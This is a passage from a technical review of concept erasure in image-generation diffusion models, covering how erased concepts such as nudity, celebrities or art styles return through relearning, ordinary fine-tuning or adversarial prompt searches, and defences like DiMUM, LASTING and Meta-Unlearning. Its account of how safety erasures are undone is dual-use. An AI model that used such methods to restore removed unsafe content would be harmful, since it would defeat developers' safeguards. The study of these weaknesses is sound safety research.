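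In this test, heavy damage and slow recovery go together. All six models with an FID above 30 scored below 8. Within a single method, more damaged models also tend to resist recovery more. From the nudity test to the parachute test, SalUn's FID falls from 33.5 to 18.8 and its KRS rises from 8 to 85, while ED's FID falls from 233 to 18.6 and its KRS rises from 7 to 52. The two tests use different detectors and prompts, so damage isn't the only difference within these pairs. ED also resists recovery of the garbage truck with an FID of only 19.2, so an undamaged model doesn't always recover quickly.

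Changes in the damaged models during relearning suggest why they were slow. In 500 steps, the ED model's FID on everyday captions dropped from 233 to 59, although it was training on pictures of the erased concept. Much of the early training apparently went into relearning how to draw ordinary scenes. The plain test found nudity in only 7% of the relearned model's images, but a search for adversarial prompts raised this to 47%, up from 2% with the same search before relearning. The training had therefore restored more than the KRS shows. The SH model barely changed by comparison, with its FID falling from 129 to 118 and its nudity rate under the prompt search rising from 6% to 9%.

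"Long-term forgetting" therefore covers at least two conditions. Some models are slow to recover a concept because erasure damaged their drawing in general. Others still draw everything else about as well as before, and only the erased concept is slow to return. AdvUnlearn, UCE, MACE and SPM account for seven of the eight models in this low-damage group. In these seven, erasure changed what the model draws for the prompt but left most or all of the weights that draw the picture the same, so the name "targeted replacement" doesn't fit them if it means that parachutes have moved elsewhere in the network.

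### Why does UCE resist?

UCE is hard to explain with any account based on the manifold. It edits only the link between the prompt and the picture, and its FID of 17.05 is almost the same as the original model's, so relearning should be easy. Yet the detection rate for nudity rose only from 21.8% to 36.6%, while ESD's rose from 20.4% to 68.3%.

One possible reason is that the training and test prompts differ. For nudity, MemoRa trains on a caption that names the concept with a fixed phrase, while the test prompts come from a public benchmark and mostly imply the concept without naming it. None of the 14 sample prompts in the paper uses the word from the training caption. If UCE has redirected many wordings, training may restore the concept for one phrase but not the others. ESD's edit may lie in layers that every wording shares, so repairing those layers would help all the prompts at once.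 Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to check by scoring UCE's relearned model on the training caption itself.

A method can also look more resistant simply because it erased less, as UCE does with parachutes on FLUX. After relearning, the ESD model drew parachutes in 61% of images and the UCE model in 59%. But before relearning, the UCE model still drew them in 35% of images and the ESD model in none, so KRS is 37 for UCE and 61 for ESD. The starting rate can't explain the nudity result, where it was almost the same for both methods.

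Whatever its cause, UCE's slow recovery is not evidence that the model's learned distribution of images for the concept has shifted or disappeared, because the edit does not target the layers that generate those images.

### What would show that a model has left the manifold?

FID compares the mean and spread of two sets of image features, so it mixes up two very different faults. Suppose that real images vary along one feature with a standard deviation of 1 and don't vary at all along a second feature. Model A draws only typical images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the first feature. Model B has the right variety, but all its images are shifted by 0.9 along the second. The distances are

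$$\text{A: }(1-0.1)^2=0.81,\qquad \text{B: }0.9^2=0.81$$

All of model A's images are natural, while none of model B's are. ED's nudity model may resemble both, since it constantly generates a clothed person and its images are degraded. Its FID of 233 indicates severe damage but doesn't measure how much of that damage comes from images that are off the manifold.

A low FID is equally limited, because a model could generate either a balloon or static for the prompt "parachute" and have the same FID on everyday captions.

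Polowczyk and colleagues also compare erased models with the original in a two-dimensional plot made by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. But natural images hardly vary in the directions that lead off the manifold, so a plot fitted to natural images may leave those directions out. Similarly, points floating above a tabletop overlap with points on it when seen from directly overhead. Fitting the plot to both sets together may make the height visible, but a separate cluster could still lie on the manifold. Model A, for example, would form a tight cluster of its own even though it generates only natural images.

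The size of the weight update is even less informative. ESD and AdvUnlearn made updates of similar size in the nudity comparison, and Polowczyk and colleagues reasonably conclude that size alone does not determine the kind of forgetting. But ESD changes the denoiser, while AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, where a small change can redirect every prompt. Even within one network, a large update can leave the output unchanged, as the rescaling of keys and queries showed.

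Within a single method, distance from the original weights is more useful as a warning of general damage. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2026) erased concepts one after another and found that popular methods ruined the model after only a few requests. They attribute the collapse to accumulated drift from the original weights. In the paper's appendix, a stronger method designed for erasing many concepts still collapsed after 12.

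Measuring activations instead of weights avoids the rescaling problem. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) uses the same random seeds to compare the original model with models from which six methods had erased "horse". The average shift in activations on horse prompts ranged from about 6 to 16, and it spread to related concepts in proportion to their overlap with the target. Displacement alone doesn't measure the quality of erasure, according to the paper. It also gives only the length of the shift, while the manifold hypothesis is about its direction.

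To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to split each shift into a part along the manifold and a part leading away from it. *AutoAnchor* (2026) provides suitable definitions. It treats the valid images as a manifold $\mathcal M$ in latent space and the images of the target concept as a smaller manifold $\mathcal M_u$ inside it, and it decomposes the training updates relative to $\mathcal M_u$. The same kind of split applied to a shift $v$ in the images would be

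$$v=v_{\parallel}+v_{\perp},\qquad \|v\|^2=\|v_{\parallel}\|^2+\|v_{\perp}\|^2$$

with $v_\parallel$ along $\mathcal M$ and $v_\perp$ at a right angle to it. A shift of length 5 might consist of 3 along the manifold and 4 away from it, or of 5 along it and 0 away. FID, the length of the update and a flat plot can't tell these apart.

Nobody knows where the manifold is. *MANCE* (2026), which erases concepts from a network's internal representations, estimates it only near the point being edited. It finds the local directions in which the representations of natural inputs vary, then restricts the edit to those directions. A similar estimate around the output of an erased image generator would measure how far that output is from the manifold, although a large shift could move the output to a region with few natural examples to estimate from.

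### Suppression, replacement and damage as changes in probability

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence allows a description of these changes that doesn't require finding a manifold. For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The divergence is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $p$ assigns more probability to images that are unlikely under $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value because the average is over images drawn from $p$.

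Let $q$ be the original model and $p$ the erased one. General damage means that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\cdot\mid c')\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid c'))$ is large for captions $c'$ unrelated to the concept. Replacement means that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c^*))$ is small, so the erased model generates nearly the same images for the concept's name $c$ as the original did for a surrogate $c^*$. Suppression means that $p(\cdot\mid c)$ contains few images of the concept, but the model can still produce them in some other way.

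A model can meet the last two definitions at once. If UCE makes "Van Gogh" behave like "art", it has replaced the response to the prompt but left the model largely able to generate his style. Pictures generated from the concept's name therefore can't show whether a model has suppressed the concept or relocated it, and the revised manifold hypothesis depends on that distinction.

Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, ask which distribution an erasure method should aim for. They look for the smallest departure from the original model $q$ that puts enough distance between the new model and the unwanted concept's distribution $q_u$. There are three answers, depending on how they measure departure and distance. For one unwanted concept, they are

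$$p_{\text{rev}}\propto\frac{q^{\,1+\eta}}{q_u^{\,\eta}},\qquad p_{\text{fw}}\propto q-\alpha q_u,\qquad p_{\text{lik}}\propto q\,e^{-\alpha q_u}$$

The ratio comes from reverse KL, which averages over the new model's own images. Khalafi and colleagues use the ratio form as their ESD baseline. The difference comes from forward KL, which averages over images from the original model and the unwanted concept. The exponential comes from limiting how likely the new model's images are under $q_u$. In the last two formulas, $\alpha$ sets the strength, but on a different scale in each.

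Here is an invented case with three kinds of picture. The original model answers a prompt about the sky with parachutes 20% of the time, kites 30% and empty skies 50%. The distribution for "parachute" is 90% parachutes, 9% kites and 1% empty skies. Choosing the strengths so that parachutes nearly vanish gives:

| Distribution | Parachutes | Kites | Empty skies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 30% | 50% |
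| Ratio, $\eta=1$ | 0.2% | 3.8% | 96.0% |
| Difference, $\alpha=0.22$ | 0.3% | 35.9% | 63.8% |
| Exponential, $\alpha=5.5$ | 0.2% | 27.8% | 72.0% |

All three remove nearly all the parachutes. The ratio also removes most of the kites, because it favours whatever is least like the concept and kites are fairly common under "parachute".

Khalafi and colleagues show the same effect with a mixture of three Gaussian bumps, one of which they erase. Reverse KL pushes the other two away from the erased one, while the likelihood version leaves them roughly where they were. A short calculation shows how strong the push can be. Take a retained bump centred at $m$ and an erased bump centred at $u$, with the same width. Near the retained bump, and ignoring the others, the ratio is again a Gaussian of that width, centred at

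$$(1+\eta)m-\eta u=m+\eta(m-u)$$

With $m=3$, $u=0$ and $\eta=1$, the retained bump moves to 6, twice as far from the erased one as before. Even a perfectly executed erasure may therefore move retained concepts to pictures that the original model would almost never have drawn.

The formulas also define suppression more exactly. In a part of image space where only the concept produces pictures, $q=w\,q_u$ for some weight $w$, so the ratio equals $w^{1+\eta}q_u$ and the difference equals $(w-\alpha)q_u$. Both are $q_u$ multiplied by a constant. Unless that constant is zero, parachutes become rarer as a group, but each kind of parachute picture keeps its share of the group. The exponential changes the shares because it reduces the most typical parachutes the most. In all three cases, the probability spreads over whatever else the original model draws rather than going to a chosen surrogate,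 so deliberate replacement is a different objective.

These are ideal targets, and a real network may miss them. Khalafi and colleagues call the shortfall a parametrisation gap and expect it to be large when the erasure is aggressive, when the concept is entangled with others, or when low-rank adapters limit what can change. Badly degraded images are one sign of this gap, so ED and SH may have ruined their nudity models by failing to reach a reasonable target.

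The theory does not predict relearning speed. The paper's main experiments measure how well each method removes a concept and what it preserves. For example, when erasing horses from pictures of cowboys, the likelihood version kept the cowboys closer to the originals than the ESD baseline did at the same level of removal.

### Training towards a replacement

If replacement makes forgetting last, then deliberately giving the model something else to draw should slow recovery. Many methods already train towards a surrogate. *CoreUnlearn* (2026) writes the usual objective as two terms, which in simplified form are

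$$\|f_\theta(e_u,z)-f_{\theta_0}(e_p,z)\|+\sum_n\|f_\theta(e_n,z)-f_{\theta_0}(e_n,z)\|$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction from a noisy image $z$ and a prompt vector $e$, and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The first term makes the unwanted concept $e_u$ behave like a chosen anchor $e_p$, and the second keeps the predictions for retained concepts $e_n$ unchanged. For instance, Ablating Concepts can teach a model to treat "a grumpy cat" as "a cat".

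*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model to match its prediction for another concept is a poor way to replace the unwanted one, because the noisy picture $z$ often already shows the unwanted concept. Late in denoising, when little noise remains, a Van Gogh still looks like a Van Gogh, so the prediction for another style is not a meaningful target for it.

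Their own method, DiMUM, changes the training pictures instead. It pairs prompts for the unwanted concept with real pictures of something else and trains with the ordinary denoising loss, while continuing to train on the retained pictures. To erase automobiles from a small model trained on CIFAR-10, it pairs the label "automobile" with pictures of birds. The trained model then generates birds when given that label.

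To test how well erasure lasts, Yuan and colleagues took each model after erasure and trained it further on pictures that did not include the erased concept. In the main experiment, they used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 art styles and erased Van Gogh's. DiMUM, SalUn, ED and SH used abstractionism as the replacement style. The table gives the highest percentage of images recognised as Van Gogh at any point during 10,000 steps of this further training. Before it began, the figure was at most 2% for every model.

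| Method | After 1,000 erasure steps | After 2,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| ED | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| ESD | 100 | 98 | 91 |
| SalUn | 78 | 39 | 9 |
| SH | 60 | 35 | 12 |
| DiMUM | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Surrogate training alone isn't enough to prevent recovery, since the style returned almost completely after Ablating Concepts and ED. But SalUn and SH became much more resistant with more erasure training, and their images did not get worse. Between 1,000 and 5,000 steps, SalUn's FID fell from 43.1 to 41.0 and SH's from 49.0 to 44.2 (lower is better). This is better evidence of resistance without general damage than the MemoRa comparison, because the method, concept and relearning test stay the same and only the length of erasure changes.

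General damage to the models gave no lasting protection against relearning here. After 5,000 steps, the three models that recovered most had the worst FIDs, between 54 and 71. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Sfront, which worsens the model's loss on the unwanted class, had an FID of 39.1 after erasing automobiles, compared with 16.7 for DiMUM. Relearning also brought automobiles back in 96% of the Sfront model's images. That relearning ran for 60,000 steps, compared with 500 in MemoRa, so damage may delay recovery in a short test even if it doesn't prevent it.

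The amount of erasure training also accounts for some of DiMUM's advantage on CIFAR-10. Averaged over five classes, the highest recovery after 10,000 steps of erasure was 80% for SalUn and 52% for DiMUM. After 20,000 steps, it was 51% for SalUn and 14% for DiMUM. DiMUM needed about half as many steps as SalUn for the same resistance to recovery, and comparing DiMUM at 20,000 steps with SalUn at 10,000 would have exaggerated the difference.

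### Does the replacement itself hold the concept back?

Yuan and colleagues explain the results by convergence. In a one-weight example, let the loss on the retained pictures be $\tfrac12\theta^2$, with its minimum at the original weight of 0, and let the erasure loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$. Training on both losses brings the weight to $\theta=1$. The retained loss has a slope of 1 there, so further training on the retained pictures alone takes the weight back to 0. If the retained loss also had a minimum at $\theta=2$, the same training would leave a model that reached it there. DiMUM is supposed to find such a second minimum.

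As evidence, they tracked how often the model still produced abstractionist pictures for Van Gogh prompts during relearning. After 5,000 steps of erasure, the lowest rate was 91% for DiMUM, 40% for SalUn, 35% for SH and 0% for ED. Models that kept producing abstractionist pictures also tended not to produce Van Gogh's style. But these two measures partly overlap, since a picture in one style is less likely to count as the other. A more independent test would measure the slope of the retained loss before relearning begins and check whether it predicts recovery.

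One of Yuan and colleagues' own results also seems to conflict with the explanation. DiMUM's FID rose from 40.9 after 2,000 steps to 48.1 after 5,000, which they attribute to the model not yet having converged. Yet the 5,000-step model was the most resistant of all. Perhaps resistance depends on long training on a competing answer to the prompt, whether or not the model reaches a minimum.

Even if the convergence argument is right, it applies only to training on retained pictures. MemoRa trains on pictures of the erased concept, and the loss on those can still have a steep slope at DiMUM's new minimum. The denoiser can also learn to produce abstractionist pictures for the prompt "Van Gogh" without losing its ability to produce swirling skies. DiMUM never trains on Van Gogh's pictures during erasure, so the model might still be able to finish a half-denoised one. Running MemoRa on a DiMUM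 model, or having the original model start denoising a Van Gogh and the DiMUM model finish it, would show whether the model has lost the style or only stopped producing it for that prompt.

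## Why can training on unrelated images bring a concept back?

An erased concept can return even when none of the new training pictures show it, probably because erasure also changes how the model draws other things. Training on those things repairs the damage, which moves the weights partway back to their values before erasure.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this return concept resurgence. In one respect it is better evidence of surviving knowledge than the MemoRa tests, because a model could not learn about cars, for example, from pictures of trout. The MemoRa tests trained models on pictures of the erased concept itself, so the models could have learned it again from those pictures.

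### Ordinary fine-tuning after erasure

Developers often update a released model in stages, removing some content and later training on new pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues imitated this process to test seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After each erasure, they trained the model for 1,000 steps on other pictures from the same broad domain.

In one task, researchers erased 100 celebrities and trained on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased automobiles, ships and birds together, then trained on pictures of things like trout, bees, roses and oak trees. They also erased Iron Man and trained on other fictional characters. In the last task, they erased four kinds of unsafe content, including violence and harassment, and trained on pictures for prompts that a safety classifier had never flagged.

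The only method new to this account is safe self-distillation diffusion (SDD). It trains the model's prediction for the concept's name to match its own prediction for an empty prompt. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased content, before and after the further training:

| Method | Celebrities | Three objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
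| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 | – |
| ED | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SH | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

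After training on fish and flowers, the models erased with ESD and ED drew the erased cars, ships and birds almost every time. In the MemoRa tests, however, garbage trucks erased with ED mostly did not return, even after training on images of garbage trucks. A low Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS) therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept will stay erased during ordinary use. The two studies used different erased models, detectors and training lengths, so their results don't show that unrelated images restore a concept better than images of the concept itself.

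Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. SalUn had hardly erased the three objects initially, and its starting rate varied enormously between runs. The Iron Man rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so a rise from 0 to 10% probably means three pictures out of 30. MACE's object rate fell slightly, although the paper describes modest resurgence for MACE in all four tasks.

The celebrity result also holds on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the score for ESD rose from 29.1% to 92.9%. But Iron Man did not return on that model after erasure with ESD.

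A little training can bring a concept back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 1,000 steps on 50 pictures raised the recognition rate to 16%, and 20 steps on 250 pictures raised it to 12%. Erasing more concepts at once made the problem much worse for ESD but no noticeably different for the other six methods.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE resists recovery so well because it edits only cross-attention and redirects the celebrity's name itself, rather than the words around it as MACE does. They tested UCE more harshly than the other methods, training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and the celebrities still appeared in at most 0.4% of images. But editing only cross-attention can't fully explain this, because the main ESD experiments also edited mostly those layers, and the concepts ESD had erased came back almost completely.

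After further training, a model sometimes generated an erased object that the prompt hadn't asked for. For example, a prompt for an airplane could produce an automobile. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this incidental concept resurgence. It was rare, occurring at a highest rate of about 0.8%, or some 15 prompts in 2,000, and a few of those could be classifier mistakes.

### From golf clubs to piano keyboards

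*The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) examines how unrelated the new images can be by using a curriculum, a sequence of training sets that starts close to the erased concept in meaning and moves away from it. For the golf ball, the sequence is golf club, golf tee, driving range, miniature golf, tennis ball, baseball glove, soccer ball, frisbee, yoga mat and piano keyboard. GPT-4o proposed the concepts, and similarity between text embeddings determined their order.

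The model trains on 50 pictures for each concept, for eight epochs, before moving to the next concept. A newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, made the pictures. Since a picture of a golf tee may well include a ball, the researchers told the generator to leave balls out and then used a classifier to remove any pictures that still had one.

The revival point is the number of concepts it takes before the erased model passes two tests at once. Its CLIP score must come within 0.02 of the original model's, and a classifier must find the erased concept in at least 30% of images. The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives these classifier rates for the golf ball, in percent:

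| Method | After erasure | After 4 concepts | After 7 | After 10 | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0 | 34 | 53 | 54 | 4 |
| SalUn | 0 | 35 | 53 | 46 | 3 |
| MACE | 0 | 11 | 15 | 15 | none |
| UCE | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 | none |
| Receler | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | none |
| SPM | 29 | 65 | 63 | 53 | 0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 63 | 63 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

A revival point of 0 means that the erasure had failed or nearly failed from the start. Three of these seven methods never reached the threshold, although the paper's abstract says without qualification that unlearned concepts will revive. Models erased with two of those three, MACE and UCE, still generated some golf balls by the end.

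The double threshold can also miss a concept's return. For nudity, the classifier's rate rose from 16% to 70% in the model erased with MACE and from 0% to 61% in the one erased with Receler. Neither model is listed with a revival point, because their CLIP scores stayed too low.

The curriculum alone is weak evidence about whether distance matters, because the amount of training increases with distance. ESD-u gained 34 points from the four golf concepts, 19 from the next three and only 1 from the frisbee, yoga mat and piano keyboard. Distant pictures may have less effect, or recovery may have levelled off by then. To separate these explanations, George and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of each erased model on one concept at a time, for up to 91 epochs.

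Text similarity may be the wrong measure of relatedness. In language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the return of unlearned material to shared syntax more than to shared topic. The equivalent for image models might be shared shapes and textures.

The point at which an erased concept returns also varies between studies. When Aladawi and colleagues repeated the golf ball test with ESD-u, the ball came back after training on the first concept (50 pictures) instead of the fourth.

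### When does a training step undo an erasure?

Suppose that $\mathcal L_e$ is the erasure loss, which is low when the concept is gone, and $\mathcal L_n$ is the loss on the new pictures. Their gradients are $g_e$ and $g_n$. One step of training on the new pictures changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_n$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, the two losses change by

$$\Delta\mathcal L_n\approx-\eta\,\|g_n\|^2,\qquad \Delta\mathcal L_e\approx-\eta\,g_e^{T}g_n$$

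The new loss always falls, but the erasure loss rises when $g_e^{T}g_n<0$, meaning the two gradients are more than 90° apart. Aladawi and colleagues credit this condition to George and colleagues but print it with the opposite sign. For the erasure loss to rise under plain gradient descent, the product has to be negative.

Take a model with two weights, $g_n=(3,1)$ and $\eta=0.1$. The step moves the weights by $(-0.3,-0.1)$ and lowers the new loss by about 1.0. Its effect on the erasure depends entirely on $g_e$:

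| $g_e$ | $g_e^{T}g_n$ | Change in erasure loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −2 | +0.2, so the step undoes some erasure |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | none, to first order |
| (1, 1) | 4 | −0.4, so the step strengthens the erasure |

A completed erasure should leave the model near a minimum of the erasure loss, where $g_e$ is close to zero and the condition does not apply. Training can still raise the loss because of the curvature there. For example, let $\mathcal L_e=2\theta_1^2$, with the erased model at $(0,0)$. The same step takes $\theta_1$ to −0.3 and the erasure loss to 0.18, even though the slope was zero. Now $g_e=(-1.2,0)$, its product with $g_n$ is −3.6, and the next step raises the loss to 0.72. Any movement from a minimum along a curved direction raises the loss, so only training that leaves $\theta_1$ unchanged would preserve the erasure.

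A rising erasure loss doesn't yet explain why cars come back, since a model could also move uphill by drawing rubbish. For that we need to know which way the new pictures pull. In the one-weight example of Yuan and colleagues' convergence argument, training on retained pictures took the weight back to its original value, and much the same holds for many weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $d$ the change that erasure made, so that the erased model sits at $\theta_0+d$. Suppose the original model already drew the new pictures about as well as it could. Near $\theta_0$, their loss is then roughly a constant plus $\tfrac12 d^{T}Hd$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and the gradient at the erased model is $Hd$. A training step moves the weights by $-\eta Hd$, and its overlap with the erasure is

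$$d^{T}(-\eta Hd)=-\eta\,d^{T}Hd\le 0$$

The training step points back towards the original model whenever erasure raised the loss on the new pictures, and it never points further away. For example, let $d=(1,1)$, and let the loss on the new pictures depend only on the first weight. Training returns the first weight to its old value and leaves the second where erasure put it. If erasure suppressed cars by changing the first weight, the model can then generate cars again.

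This would explain much of the table. ESD damages unrelated classes considerably, so later training has plenty to repair. UCE's objective holds the outputs for preserved concepts in place, so training on other celebrities may have almost nothing to fix. Nobody seems to have checked this directly, but it would be easy to measure how much each erasure raises the loss on the new pictures and see whether that increase predicts resurgence. The assumption also holds only approximately for the golf ball curriculum, because its pictures came from a different generator with its own visual style.

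The best evidence comes from image classifiers, where retraining a reference model is practical. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, unlearning particular training examples lowered the models' accuracy on those examples to around 50%. Training on only the remaining data then raised it to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch without the examples stayed at 50%, so the remaining data alone cannot explain the recovery.

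The same study found that weight distance and linear mode connectivity between the original and unlearned models predict how well unlearning lasts. Linear mode connectivity means that the loss stays low along the straight line between the two models' weights. An unlearned model can't easily return to the original if its weights are far away or if a region of high loss lies in between. Weight distance didn't distinguish ESD from AdvUnlearn in the MemoRa comparison, but those two methods edit different networks.

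*An Illusion of Unlearning?* describes a similar weakness in the internal features of classification models. Many unlearned models appear to have forgotten mainly because their last-layer features no longer line up with the classifier that takes them as input. In an image generator, the equivalent is a broken link between a prompt and its pictures.

### Is some resurgence inevitable?

Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that it is, using a simplified diffusion model in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. The concept occupies a subspace $\mathcal C$ of image space, and the gradients of the new training span a subspace $\mathcal S$. Projections onto the two are $P_{\mathcal C}$ and $P_{\mathcal S}$, and successful erasure means $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$. Their main result bounds the part of the training gradient that lies in the concept's subspace:

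$$\|P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t\|_F\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S})$$

Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$, and $\gamma$ measures overlap. They conclude that any overlap between the subspaces produces some resurgence.

The bound is weaker than that because $\gamma$ is the smallest eigenvalue, so a single direction of $\mathcal S$ orthogonal to $\mathcal C$ makes it zero. The inequality then reduces to a length being at least zero. Taken literally, $\gamma$ is zero unless the concept fills the whole image space, because the matrix also sends every direction outside $\mathcal S$ to zero.

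We can still calculate the gradient directly, and it isn't zero. With $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$, its part in $\mathcal C$ equals $-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal C}$ whatever the new pictures show. But what comes back is not the concept. In a direction where the training pictures have variance $v$, the best coefficient for predicting noise is

$$w=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t v+1-\alpha_t}$$

Let $\alpha_t=0.5$. If the original pictures varied in the concept's direction with $v=4$, the original coefficient was 0.28. Erasure sets it to 0. New pictures without the concept have $v=0$ in that direction, and training on them moves the coefficient to 1.41. This is well above the original value, and the model now treats everything in the concept's direction as noise and removes it, so it would draw no cars.

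A second bound in the paper allows weights to move furthest where the new pictures vary least, which is this same case. The theory therefore explains why further training disturbs the erased directions, but not why the old pictures reappear. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only linear models.

### Deleted photographs that return after later deletions

Further erasure can also undo earlier erasure. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the deletion of single training pictures, as when one person after another asks a company to remove a photograph. They deleted up to 300 photographs, one at a time, from a face generator trained on CelebA-HQ, then rechecked the early ones. Some that had passed the test right after deletion had become recoverable again, even though nobody had put the deleted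 pictures back into the training data.

They call this sequential reappearance. A copy-detection network scores how similar the model's output is to the deleted photograph, and a score below 0.7 counts as forgotten. The table gives results after 300 deletions, averaged over three runs. Reappearance is the share of initially forgotten photographs that the final model could reproduce:

| Method | Similarity right after deletion | Reappearance | FID |
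|---|---|---|---|
| LASTING | 0.24 | 3.1% | 23.1 |
| SISS | 0.29 | 7.9% | 21.8 |
| Forward KL | 0.22 | 19.1% | 33.4 |
| ReTrack | 0.35 | 49.8% | 28.3 |
| Prompt-Free | 0.38 | 52.3% | 21.9 |
| ED | 0.19 | 53.9% | 135.0 |

ED deleted concepts the most thoroughly at first, but its deletions were the least durable. Results for Forward KL, the method of Khalafi and colleagues, varied so much between runs that their average is not very informative.

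As in the *UNO* experiment on faces, the generator takes no prompt, so there is no prompt link to repair. The gradient condition still applies. Each new deletion trains the model to forget one photograph and keep generating the retained faces, but the objective does nothing to preserve earlier deletions.

To find out which photographs would return, Kim and colleagues looked at the model's denoising loss around each one. Right after deletion, the loss on the photograph $a$ itself should be high. They then search for a tiny change $\delta$ to the pixels that lowers the loss as much as possible. Recovery accessibility is the relative drop:

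$$\text{RecAccess}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{L(a)-L(a+\delta)}{L(a)}\right\}$$

In a hypothetical example, the loss is 0.40 on a deleted photograph of a face and 0.30 on an almost identical photograph, which gives a score of 0.25. The model no longer denoises the deleted photograph well, but it still denoises the similar one fairly well.

Photographs with higher scores were more likely to return within the next 30 deletions. For four methods, the probability that a photograph that returned had a higher score than one that stayed forgotten (the area under the ROC curve) was between 0.67 and 0.75, where 0.5 would be chance. The score is useful but leaves a lot unexplained.

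LASTING is a deletion method based on this measure. At every step, it finds the nearby picture that is easiest to denoise and applies the deletion to that picture instead of the original photograph. In one run with 200 deletions, using the easiest neighbour lowered reappearance from 5.5% with plain SISS to 2.5%, while using a random neighbour raised it to 23.7% and using the hardest raised it to 37.2%.

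The search makes LASTING take 960 seconds per photograph, nearly four times as long as the 258 seconds SISS takes. To match that computing time, Kim and colleagues gave SISS extra training steps. The extra steps against the same photograph made the deletion look better at first, with similarity right after deletion falling from 0.28 to 0.07, but reappearance tripled from 9.7% to 31.0%. Longer erasure had the opposite effect when Yuan and colleagues tested SalUn and SH, but those methods trained the model towards a replacement style.

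LASTING's lead is less clear on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After 30 deletions, 88.3% of cases remained forgotten with LASTING, compared with 93.3% for ReTrack and 66.7% for SISS. All these targets are individual memorised pictures, whereas a concept such as "golf ball" covers a wide range of pictures that a search around one photograph would never reach.

### Training the model to resist

If aligned gradients bring concepts back, a method could try to arrange them differently before release. Meta-Unlearning, the approach of Gao et al., does this by rehearsing the relearning. At each round, it makes a copy of the erased model, trains the copy briefly on pictures of the concept, and then adjusts the released weights so that the training would have gone badly. Let $\mathcal L_c$ and $\mathcal L_r$ be the losses on concept pictures and retained pictures, with gradients $g_c$ and $g_r$. For one rehearsal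 step of size $\tau$, the quantity to minimise is approximately

$$-\mathcal L_c+\tau\,\|g_c\|^2+\tau\zeta\,g_c^{T}g_r$$

where $\zeta$ sets the weight of the last term. The first term keeps the model bad at the concept. The second flattens the slope, so that training on the concept starts slowly. The third pushes the two gradients more than 90° apart, so that anybody who relearns the concept also ruins the model's retained knowledge. Gao et al. describe this as self-destruction. Someone who retrains the model to show nudity should find that it can no longer draw skin.

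The third term, meant to hinder people who want the concept back, should also keep it from returning when people train on harmless pictures, at least for the first few steps. With $g_c=(1,0)$ and $g_r=(-2,1)$, the dot product is −2. A step of size 0.1 that lowers the concept loss by 0.1 raises the retained loss by 0.2. Because the dot product is the same in either order, a step of the same size that lowers the retained loss raises the concept loss by 0.2.

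The trap also has almost no effect if the model draws the retained pictures as well as it can, because $g_r$ is then close to zero. For the trap to work, the released model has to be somewhat worse on the retained pictures than it could be, and ordinary training will move the weights away from the point where the approximation holds.

Gao et al. add the meta objective to ESD, SDD, UCE and RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL. Their tests include further training on pictures of the concept and on harmless pictures. According to Aladawi and colleagues, the procedure takes about two hours and more than 40 GB of graphics memory because it has to differentiate through the rehearsed training steps. They also object that self-destruction affects customers with legitimate pictures as well as attackers. They compared the procedure with projected gradient unlearning, a defence that needs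 less compute and restricts the directions in which the weights can move, and found that neither method was better for every concept.

Resilient safety-driven unlearning (ResAlign), which targets unsafe content, also prepares the model for later fine-tuning. Any method that simulates fine-tuning may not fully protect against training it didn't simulate, such as training with a different learning rate, with an adapter in other layers, or for much longer.

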